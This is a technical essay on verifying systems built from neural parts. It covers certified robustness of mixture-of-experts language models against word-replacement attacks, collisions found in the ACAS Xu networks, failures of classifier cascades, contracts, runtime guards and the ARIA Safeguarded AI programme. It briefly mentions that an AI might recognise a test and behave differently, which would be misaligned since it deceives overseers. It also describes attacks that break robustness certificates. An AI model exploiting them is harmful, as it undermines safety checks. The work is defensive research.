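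The same paper combines an ordinary mixture with a more robust one, and gives the robust one at least half of the weight. A simple calculation shows how this can help. Let a verified classifier have weight $\alpha$, and suppose that its chosen label always leads every other label by at least $m$, with scores between 0 and 1. The unverified classifier can favour another label by at most 1, so the combination keeps the verified label if

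$$\alpha m > 1 - \alpha .$$

*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) calculates certified distances for a combination of two classifiers when one of them uses randomized smoothing. This offers a way to verify one part of a mixture and leave another unverified. For example, if the verified part has 80% of the weight and its top class leads every other class by more than 0.25 in probability, the unverified part can't change the prediction. But the verified part needs a guaranteed share of the weight, and an ordinary router can reduce any expert's share to zero.

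### Certifying text by hiding words

None of these methods yet provides a useful proof for a large language model. Randomized smoothing can be applied to models of that size because it only requires running the model many times. For text, the usual method hides words instead of adding noise to numbers. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes this method, called RanMASK, which replaces randomly chosen words in each copy of the text with a blank marker before the vote.

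Suppose that an attacker replaces $d$ words in a text of $n$ words, and that each copy keeps $s$ words visible. The probability that a copy shows at least one of the replaced words is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\bigg/\binom{n}{s}.$$

In the other copies, the replaced words are hidden, so the original and altered texts look identical and get the same answer. The attacker can therefore affect only a share $\Delta$ of the votes. If the original answer has a share $p$ and $p - \Delta$ is above one half, the attacker can't overturn it.

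For one replaced word, $\Delta$ is the share of words that stay visible. If the method hides 90% of the words and 95% of the votes agree, at least 85% must still agree after the attack. If the method hides 20%, the attacker might affect 80% of the votes, so no certificate is possible.

Zeng and colleagues use a tighter condition,

$$p - \beta\Delta > 0.5,$$

where $\beta$ is the probability that the classifier gives the original answer on those copies of the original text that show a word the attacker would replace. The theorem is correct, but its use depends on knowing $\beta$. They estimated it by averaging over randomly chosen positions, found that it was close to $p$ when many words changed, and then used $p$ in its place. An attacker doesn't choose positions at random, however, and would replace the words that matter most.

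### CertMoE

Wang, Gao and colleagues argue that such certificates are unreliable for mixtures, because changing a word can change which experts run, and therefore the function to be certified. CertMoE therefore adds a separate certificate for the router.

The method first reduces each layer's routing to a single list of the experts that the router selects for the most tokens in the text. It repeats this on many masked copies of the text and ranks the experts by how often they make the list. The $Z$ highest-ranked experts form a pool, where $Z$ is larger than $K$, the number of experts that run for each token. For Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B on one dataset, the pool has 12 of the 60 experts, which leaves 495 possible sets of four.

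CertMoE then checks that replacing up to a certain number of words can't bring an outside expert into the list of the top $K$. Let $q_e$ be the share of masked copies in which expert $e$ makes the list. The condition is

$$\min_{e\,\in\,\text{top }K} q_e \;-\; \max_{j\,\notin\,\text{pool}} q_j \;>\; 2\beta\Delta ,$$

where $\beta$ now refers to the selection of an expert instead of an answer. The factor of two allows for the selected experts losing support while an outsider gains it.

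Next, CertMoE restricts the model so that the router still calculates its scores but can pick only from the pool in each layer. It then uses an existing method to certify the restricted model's majority vote. The final certificate covers the smallest number of replaced words allowed by any of the checks, so a single unstable layer can reduce that number to zero.

Each check can also fail by chance, because it relies on a sample. If each of $L$ layers has a failure probability of at most $\alpha$ and the vote has one of at most $\delta$, the probability that everything holds is at least

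$$1 - L\alpha - \delta .$$

Wang, Gao and colleagues set $L\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 0.05 each, so the stated confidence is 90%.

They tested CertMoE on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE-Instruct, with 100 test inputs each from SST-2 and AGNews. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, which the model labels positive or negative, and AGNews contains news items on four topics. The base methods were RanMASK and SelfDenoise. SelfDenoise, described in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), has a language model fill in or remove the blanks before classification.

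Three attack programs then tried to change the vote by misspelling or replacing no more words than the certificate allowed. A certificate counts as violated if any attack succeeded. The table gives the results on SST-2.

| Model | Base method | Certified by the base method | Violated | Certified with CertMoE | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | RanMASK | 94% | 33% | 64% | 6% |
| Qwen | SelfDenoise | 96% | 39% | 42% | 12% |
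| DeepSeek | RanMASK | 89% | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| DeepSeek | SelfDenoise | 86% | 39% | 22% | 0% |
| Phi | RanMASK | 94% | 36% | 38% | 0% |
| Phi | SelfDenoise | 90% | 36% | 31% | 0% |

One sentence that RanMASK certified was "it is one of the most honest films ever made about hollywood". Replacing "honest" with "franco" changed RanMASK's vote, although the certificate guaranteed that no such replacement could. CertMoE did not certify this sentence because the routing was too unstable.

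The improvement was less consistent on AGNews. Violation rates were between 8% and 30% for the base methods and between 0% and 17% for CertMoE. With SelfDenoise on Qwen, the rate fell only from 17.9% to 17.3%, still above the 10% allowed at the stated confidence level.

The zero violation counts also come from small samples. With no violations among 22 certificates, the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%. CertMoE takes roughly twice as long as RanMASK, but only when someone requests a certificate.

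The method certified no inputs when it required the selected experts to stay exactly the same. This is strong evidence that the requirement is too strict to be useful for such models, at least with this method.

### Whether routing explains the violations

The attacks show that many of the base methods' certificates were wrong, but they don't show that routing was the cause. Randomized smoothing gives a good reason to doubt that it was. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) says the method "makes no assumptions about the base classifier's architecture", and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes it as a wrapper for any black-box model.

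By the masking argument, a mixture's jumps can't make a correctly calculated certificate wrong, though they may mean that fewer inputs qualify for one. When the replaced words are hidden, the original and altered texts produce the same masked copy, so the mixture selects the same experts and gives the same answer. When a replaced word is visible, the argument already allows for any change in the answer, including one caused by different experts.

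One possible exception is that some mixtures, as Puigcerver and colleagues mention, limit how many tokens an expert can process and ignore the excess. If texts processed together share that limit, the output for one text can depend on the others, and the model is no longer a fixed function of its input. Wang, Gao and colleagues don't report that this happened, and their argument is about the change of experts itself.

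The way the experiments calculated certificates is a more likely cause. Each copy hid 20% of the words, so a single replaced word stayed visible in about 80% of the copies. This makes a certificate impossible, even with the exact value of $\beta$. The product $\beta\Delta$ is the share of copies that show the word and get the original answer. Subtracting it from $p$ leaves the share that hide the word and get the original answer, which is at most about 20%, far below the required half. Substituting $p$ for $\beta$ gives $p(1-\Delta)$, which is also at most about 20%.

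For two labels, CertMoE's own condition for the vote reduces to the same inequality. By this arithmetic, hardly any SST-2 sentences should have received a certificate, yet the base methods certified between 86% and 96%. The paper says it estimated the constants by sampling and leaves the details to a supplement. Whatever values it used, the certificates can't follow from the stated condition at that masking rate.

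*CR-UTP* (2024), which applies masking to another kind of attack, also states that the probability of hiding each hostile token must exceed one half. The mistake may not be limited to mixtures. *MaskPure* (2024) lists a median certified robustness of one word for RanMASK with 40% of the words hidden, even though 40% is below one half.

The router's certificate also depends on a value, $\beta$, that CertMoE cannot fully measure. $\beta$ is the larger of two probabilities, one for the original text and one for the attacked text, but CertMoE samples masked copies of the original only. Setting $\beta$ to 1 would be safe, but with 20% masking, certifying against a single replaced word would then require a lead of more than 1.6, and no lead can exceed 1. The stated 90% confidence covers sampling errors in the vote and selection shares, but not a wrong value of $\beta$.

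The experiments with different pool sizes also count against the explanation, because the theorem is supposed to hold for a pool of any size. For Qwen on SST-2 with RanMASK, a pool of 12 experts gave a violation rate of 6%. Pools of 24, 36 and 48 gave rates between 41% and 48%, higher than the 33% for RanMASK without any routing check. Wang, Gao and colleagues say large pools constrain the router too little. That might explain why the benefit disappears, but not why certificates with a stated confidence of 90% failed almost half the time. The team chose the pool size on separate validation data, so the low rate at 12 is better seen as a result of tuning than of the theorem.

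The paper tests only mixtures and omits the obvious control, a dense model, which has no router. If RanMASK's certificates failed as often on a dense model of similar ability, routing could not be the main cause. The paper also tries a masking rate of 40% for the vote, but none above 50%, where RanMASK's certificates could be valid.

### What the lower violation rates show

CertMoE's certificates may fail less often partly because they allow fewer word replacements. Taking the smallest result from all the checks can only lower the number allowed, and an attacker who may replace one word is less likely to succeed than one who may replace three. The paper doesn't report the average number allowed. But for two models on SST-2, CertMoE's violation rates were lower throughout when compared at equal attack strengths, so the lower number is probably not the whole explanation.

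CertMoE might also be picking out the easier inputs. It filtered very well for Qwen with RanMASK, where the number of certificates fell from 94 to 64 while the number that survived the attacks fell only from 63 to 60. A fair comparison would keep only RanMASK's 64 certificates with the clearest majorities. If as many of those survived the attacks, the router's stability would add no information beyond the vote.

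Keeping a text's top experts in the pool also doesn't guarantee that the restricted model gives the same output as the complete model, though CertMoE's proof assumes it does. When four experts run per token, a 20-token sentence involves 80 selections in each layer. An expert selected for only one token can matter for that token but be missing from the text's list of top experts. If the pool leaves that expert out, the restricted model has to use a different one.

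The proof also draws a conclusion about a single run of the original model from the majority vote of the restricted one, a step that a smoothing certificate doesn't cover. The pools come from the original text, so someone who receives only the attacked text would build different ones.

CertMoE is therefore more useful as a warning system than as a proof. It can show whether a certificate failed because of the routing or the vote, which could help developers find unstable layers. Its results are also a reason to test certificates with attacks, for any model design.

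### Smoothing a mixture without looking inside

Developers who want valid certificates for a mixture can use ordinary masking with a safe constant and hide most of the words. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formula for hiding each token independently with probability $m$. After an attack on $d$ tokens, the original answer keeps a share of at least

$$p - (1 - m^d),$$

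or zero if this is negative. With 90% of the tokens hidden and two replaced, an answer that had 95% of the votes keeps at least 76%. The calculation is the same for mixtures and dense models.

The drawback is that the model sees very little of each text. Huang and colleagues ran RanMASK on a dense model, RoBERTa, which they had trained on masked text. With 90% of the words hidden, its accuracy on film reviews averaging 231 words fell from 93.5% to 86.9%, and the median certificate covered two replaced words. Short sentences are harder still. Zeng and colleagues found it hard or even impossible to train a classifier for SST-2 with 90% of the words hidden.

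A certificate against any replacement can also be too strict. If someone replaces "honest" with "dishonest" in the sentence about Hollywood, a good classifier should change its answer, but a classifier certified against any one-word replacement must keep the same answer.

*Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) also uses smoothing to certify averages of several differently trained classifiers. In all these cases, the guarantee comes from testing the combined output. It doesn't use proofs about single experts, and dividing the model into experts doesn't make it easier to obtain.

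Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest extending their approach to text generation by treating each new token as a classification. The failure probabilities would then add up, so keeping the total at 10% for a 200-token answer would require a failure probability of at most 0.05% for each token. Each token would also need its own vote over many masked copies.

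## Checking a whole system built from verified parts

A system can be unsafe even when developers have proved something about each of its networks and choose among them by a rule that anyone can read. This has happened with aircraft collision-avoidance networks and with groups of classifiers that certify their own answers.

### Forty-five networks for one aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it either reports "clear of conflict" or advises a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table, and these take up less than three megabytes.

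To make each lookup faster, the researchers divided the work among 45 networks. A fixed rule selects one of them based on the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft are too close in altitude, which has nine. The selected network receives the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the "intruder") and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores each of the five possible pieces of advice, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

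This amounts to a mixture of experts with an unusually simple router. People wrote the rule that chooses among the networks, so the router is easy to read. Only one network runs at a time, so outputs are never blended, and each network has just 300 neurons.

### What the first proofs covered

In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues used their solver to check ten properties of single networks. The solver proved that none of the 42 networks they tested ever reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. It also proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left.

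Other results were less clear. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The solver found violations in 35 networks and proved the property for only one. Katz and colleagues explain that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the specification had required something the system didn't need. The solver also used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues could not fully guarantee that its proofs were sound.

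Each property covers only what one network advises at one moment, so proving it does not establish where the aircraft will be a minute later. Suppose an intruder is directly ahead, the network used after "left" advice advises right, and the network used after "right" advice advises left. Neither network outputs "clear of conflict", so both satisfy the property. But the aircraft turns left for one second and right for the next, and flies almost straight at the intruder.

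Katz and colleagues set out to prove that the scores were sensible, and didn't claim to have ruled out collisions. In 2026, *Conv-Reluplex* still cited their success as a sign that the method could verify real-world networks. That is a reasonable claim about the solver, but we can learn little from it about whether aircraft that follow the advice will collide.

### What happened when the aircraft moved

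*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) checked the whole system by combining the networks with equations for how aircraft move. Its assumptions were generous: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. A collision means the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation.

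Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. For each group of similar collisions, they calculated where the two aircraft would have been one second earlier under each possible piece of advice. Then they ran the networks to find which of those positions would have led the system to give that advice. They repeated this, second by second, until no earlier positions were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart, where the system isn't yet active. If the aircraft got that far apart, Bak and Tran had found a route from an ordinary start to a collision.

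The check would be impossible if it had to consider every decimal place, so the researchers studied a version of the system that rounds positions, speeds and angles before it runs a network. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the collisions fall into 1,267,200 groups, and a computer can check each group separately.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding, the original system also had collisions. In one, the aircraft starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but it flies too slowly to get out of the way. In another, the intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system advises a turn that brings it back.

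These collisions are strong evidence against the networks because they happened under such generous assumptions, without the noisy sensors, delays and turning intruders that a real aircraft would face. But they don't show that dividing the job among 45 networks was the mistake, since a single network with the same range would have reacted just as late in the slow-aircraft case. In a third case, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the number representing the intruder's direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, although the direction had barely changed. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause.

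Random testing finds some of these collisions, but it rarely finds the more surprising ones. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When they were approaching each other's altitude, only about one batch in 14 contained a collision. Across 150 million encounters of this second kind, the fastest aircraft to collide was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

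### Repairs and verified versions

Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range, probably with retrained networks, might prevent the late turns. Another possible repair is to add "do not turn" to the list of advice, because "clear of conflict" allows the aircraft to make any turn.

They also proved that, with the existing networks, the version with rounding has no collisions if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, which is faster than most unmanned aircraft fly, and the collision at 964 feet per second shows that the safe range can't extend much lower.

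The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot width of the danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran say existing methods could close this gap, essentially by enlarging the region they check. The proof applies to an aircraft only if its software rounds the inputs. Rounding would make the advice slightly less precise, but it would turn the networks into something like a large table that a computer can check exhaustively.

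Other researchers had earlier verified Horizontal CAS, a similar but simpler system with fewer and smaller networks. Their method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots, which Bak and Tran's proof leaves out. But their verification covered only one speed for each aircraft, 200 and 185 feet per second, and took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's method found a proof for the larger ACAS Xu networks, with rounding and the same two speeds, in about a minute. Researchers have also verified the full set of 45 networks for particular encounters with a small range of starting positions.

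### Classifiers that certify their own answers

The aircraft example involves motion and time, but proofs about parts can fail to combine even when a system answers only once. A certified classifier returns a label and, when it can, a certificate that small changes to the input won't change the label. Few classifiers can certify every input, so developers sometimes arrange several in a cascade, which runs them in a fixed order and returns the first label that comes with a certificate. If none can certify its label, the cascade returns the last classifier's label without a certificate.

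*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a cascade's certificates can be wrong even though each one comes from a classifier whose own certificates are correct.

Suppose the input is a single number and a certificate must cover changes of up to 1. The first classifier outputs "stop" below 5 and "go" at 5 or above. The second does the same with a boundary at 2. The table shows the results for two inputs.

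| Input | First classifier | Second classifier | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | "Stop", 0.5 from its boundary, no certificate | "Go", 2.5 from its boundary, certificate | "Go", with a certificate |
| 3.9 | "Stop", 1.1 from its boundary, certificate | Does not run | "Stop", with a certificate |

The inputs are only 0.6 apart, so the certificate at 4.5 rules out any answer but "go" at 3.9, but the cascade answers "stop" there. The certificates are still correct for each classifier on its own. The second classifier would answer "go" at 3.9, but the cascade doesn't use it for that input.

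The certificate covers the second classifier's answer but not the choice of classifier, which can change within the certified region. The convexity rule doesn't cover stability, so it doesn't help.

Mangal and colleagues tested cascades of two to seven image classifiers that Wong and colleagues published in 2018. Their attack searches for a small change to an image that makes the cascade switch to a classifier with a different answer. The table gives four of their results. Figures are percentages of the test images, except in the last column.

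| Images and permitted change to each pixel | Guaranteed for the best single classifier | Claimed for the cascade | Correct and unbroken after the attack | Share of the cascade's correct certificates that the attack broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% | 88.7% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 7.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 46.4% | 56.7% | 50.1% | 11.5% |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.8% | 16.0% |

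In the first row, the cascade lost most of the best classifier's guaranteed accuracy, although it had appeared to add less than one percentage point to it. According to the paper, the cascades' accuracy under attack was "almost always lower" than the guaranteed accuracy of the best single classifier. In the full results, this happened with only seven of the 15 cascades, and all seven classify digits. The cascades for photographs stayed above that guarantee under this attack, though a stronger attack might break more of their certificates.

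### A vote that keeps the guarantee

As a replacement, Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote. Every classifier runs on every input, and the label with the most votes wins. Let $V_1(y)$ be the votes for label $y$ from classifiers that certify their answers, and $V_0$ the votes for any label from classifiers that don't. The winning label $y$ gets a certificate if

$$V_1(y) > V_0 + V_1(j) \quad \text{for every other label } j.$$

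Within the permitted changes, a classifier that has certified its answer can't change its vote. In the worst case, all the others switch to the same rival. If the condition holds, the winner still has more votes than that rival.

Suppose the two classifiers in the example each have half of the votes. At 4.5, one certifies "go" and the other has no certificate, so the condition fails and the vote correctly gets no certificate. If a third classifier with an equal vote also certified "go", that label would have two thirds of the votes against one third, and the certificate would be valid.

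Whether voting improves on a single classifier depends on how much the classifiers' successes overlap. Mangal and colleagues imagine three classifiers, each correct and certified on 50 of 100 inputs. If exactly two of them succeed on each of the first 75 inputs, the vote is correct and certified on all 75. Three classifiers that succeeded on entirely separate inputs would never produce a certified majority. A good vote therefore needs classifiers that differ but still cover many of the same inputs, which Mangal and colleagues found hard to achieve on realistic data. This requirement is a poor fit for a mixture that runs only a few experts on each input.

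### Stating what each part assumes

Engineers can try to prevent such failures by writing a contract for each part that states what the part assumes about what it receives and what it guarantees about what it produces. To combine the parts, they have to prove that each part meets its contract and that every assumption follows from another part's guarantee or from a stated fact about the surroundings. A contract would have exposed the problem in the cascade, because the cascade's certificate assumes that the same classifier continues to decide the output, and no other part guarantees this.

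For example, a delivery cart drives at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and a neural network estimates the distance from camera images twice a second. Under the network's contract, the estimate is wrong by at most 2 metres in daylight. The brakes slow the cart by 5 metres per second every second, and the controller applies them as soon as an estimate is 17 metres or less.

If the last estimate before braking was above 17 metres, the real distance was above 15. The cart travels 5 metres before the next estimate, which leaves more than 10. The braking distance is

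$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 \text{ metres},$$

so the cart stops in time. If the developers later replace the network, they have to check only that the new one meets the same contract. They don't have to repeat the calculation about the brakes.

Suppose that at dusk the estimates are wrong by up to 4 metres. The cart might then start to brake with only just over 8 metres left, and it could hit the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second. The proof about the controller is still correct, but one of its assumptions no longer holds. The network's contract is also the hardest to prove, because nobody has a formal description of every image a camera might take in daylight. Engineers would probably rely on tests for that contract, and the conclusion about the whole cart would be no more certain than those tests.

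Contracts need extra care when two parts feed each other, as an aircraft's position and the advice it receives do. Suppose parts A and B each receive the other's output, and each guarantees an output of at most 10 if its input is at most 10. Both contracts hold even if both outputs are 1,000, because then neither assumption is true. To rule this out, the engineers also have to show that both outputs start at 10 or less and that each depends only on the other's earlier output. The limit then carries over from each step to the next.

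*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the thesis of a British research programme, lists two works on combining guarantees in this way. In one of them, Žikelić and colleagues (2023) split a simulated navigation task into stages and trained a separate neural controller for each. Each controller has a certificate that it will reach the end of its stage and avoid unsafe states with at least a certain probability. Each stage ends where the next can begin, so the probabilities multiply. If three stages each succeed with at least 99% probability, all three succeed with at least 0.99³, or about 97%, probability. These guarantees combine well because the method trains the networks and their certificates together for a known simulated world.

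An assumption can also limit the conditions in which a system operates. Bak and Tran's result for fast aircraft is in effect a contract. It guarantees no collision at any of the once-a-second checks as long as the aircraft flies fast enough, its sensors are perfect and the intruder flies straight. Such limits are useful only if the system can detect when it is about to exceed them and respond safely. An aircraft can measure its own speed, but it can't know whether an intruder will keep flying straight.

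### A simple guard around an unverified part

Another approach is to leave the network unverified and prove properties of a simpler component that can override it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend that engineers rely less on AI components by surrounding them with simpler guards, some of which can be verified by conventional methods.

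Suppose that a neural network plans the cart's route and speed, and that a guard receives the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle from a reliable range sensor. Twice a second, the guard lets the cart continue at speed $v$ only if

$$d \ge 0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The first term is the distance the cart travels before the next check, and the second is its braking distance. At 10 metres per second, the sum is 15 metres, and the guard brakes if the obstacle is closer than that. At the previous check, half a second before the guard brakes, the obstacle was at least 15 metres away, so at least 10 metres are left, enough to stop.

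This argument holds whether the planner is an undivided network, a mixture of experts or a random number generator. An engineer who only needs to prevent collisions with stationary obstacles therefore doesn't need to verify the experts or the router.

But the guard needs reliable information, which is often the hardest part to provide. If it got the distance from the same camera network as the planner, neither would detect a pedestrian the network missed. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. The emergency action also has to be safe from every state in which the guard might take over. Ammann plans for this by certifying the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, instead of assuming the backup is safe.

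Guards work best when a simple program can check the requirement. For example, a guard can stop an AI agent from spending more than £1,000 a day, whatever the agent intends.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend these methods to much more capable AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes systems with three components: a world model, which represents mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The specification might, for example, limit the probability that a DNA synthesis machine makes something harmful.

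Proponents mainly argue that testing isn't enough against an intelligent adversary. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and an AI might recognise a test and behave differently during it. A proof also covers inputs that nobody thought to test. Proponents add that the rarity of such proofs today is only weak evidence that they will stay rare, because AI is rapidly getting better at mathematics and could do much of the work of writing them.

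Critics accept that verification works for software and microchips, but doubt that it can give strong guarantees about the physical world. They point to the Mars rover *Perseverance*, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain design errors in its landing computer. The proofs didn't cover the weather on Mars or a broken transistor. By one analysis, software has accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Carmakers have strong financial reasons to prove that self-driving cars can't crash, but they don't sell cars with such proofs.

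The DNA example shows how large the gap can be. In 2022, researchers ran one of the most advanced cell simulations, which covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the biological knowledge such proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

A proof can sometimes rely on a cautious rule instead of an accurate simulation. For example, a synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list, and a verifier could prove that the machine obeys this rule without modeling the human body. But people would have to decide what goes on the list, and the machine would refuse many harmless and useful sequences. So the disagreement is partly about how cautious a specification can be before the system stops being worth using.

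### Who writes the specification, and whether the model holds

Better AI may make proofs easier to produce, but people still have to decide what to prove. Ammann accepts this and writes that as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and ways for the people affected by a system to have a say in which risks are acceptable. ACAS Xu shows why even a small system needs this kind of scrutiny. One of its specifications forbade behaviour that turned out to be harmless, and the others didn't mention collisions.

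The world model can also be wrong in ways the proof doesn't reveal. Suppose a verifier proves that the risk of a disaster is one in a million according to the model, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall risk could then be as high as about 1%, and a better proof would not reduce it. Ammann's programme includes plans to monitor systems while they run and compare what happens with the model's predictions. This would catch some errors, but a model can match every observation until the first unusual event.

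Bak and Tran's work suggests that a verifier using a simplified model can be very useful for finding dangerous designs, even when its proofs fall well short of a guarantee. If a system fails in the idealised model, it has a fault that engineers should fix, though passing doesn't rule out failure in the real world. Bak and Tran's search found such faults in under a minute.

### Where ARIA's programme stands

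Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. It is the largest test of these ideas described here. When the programme began in 2024, its goals were to show that advanced AI could manage systems such as power grids and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

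ARIA has since cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, and moved the money to software tools for formal verification. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explains that general AI systems were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

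The agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, but let the existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency now funds eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

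ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, and it still hopes to return to physical systems. Even so, the change brings its near-term work closer to what the critics accept. The permitted behaviour of a firewall is much easier to specify than the safe operation of a power grid, and verifying software doesn't require a model of the weather. Combining verified parts also has a precedent. In an earlier American military programme, systems with verified components, including a helicopter with a crew, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

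ARIA is inviting further proposals, and the current round closes on 31 October 2026. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, a separate team will attack each verified system. Such attacks can reveal a missing requirement or a false assumption that the proof would not expose.
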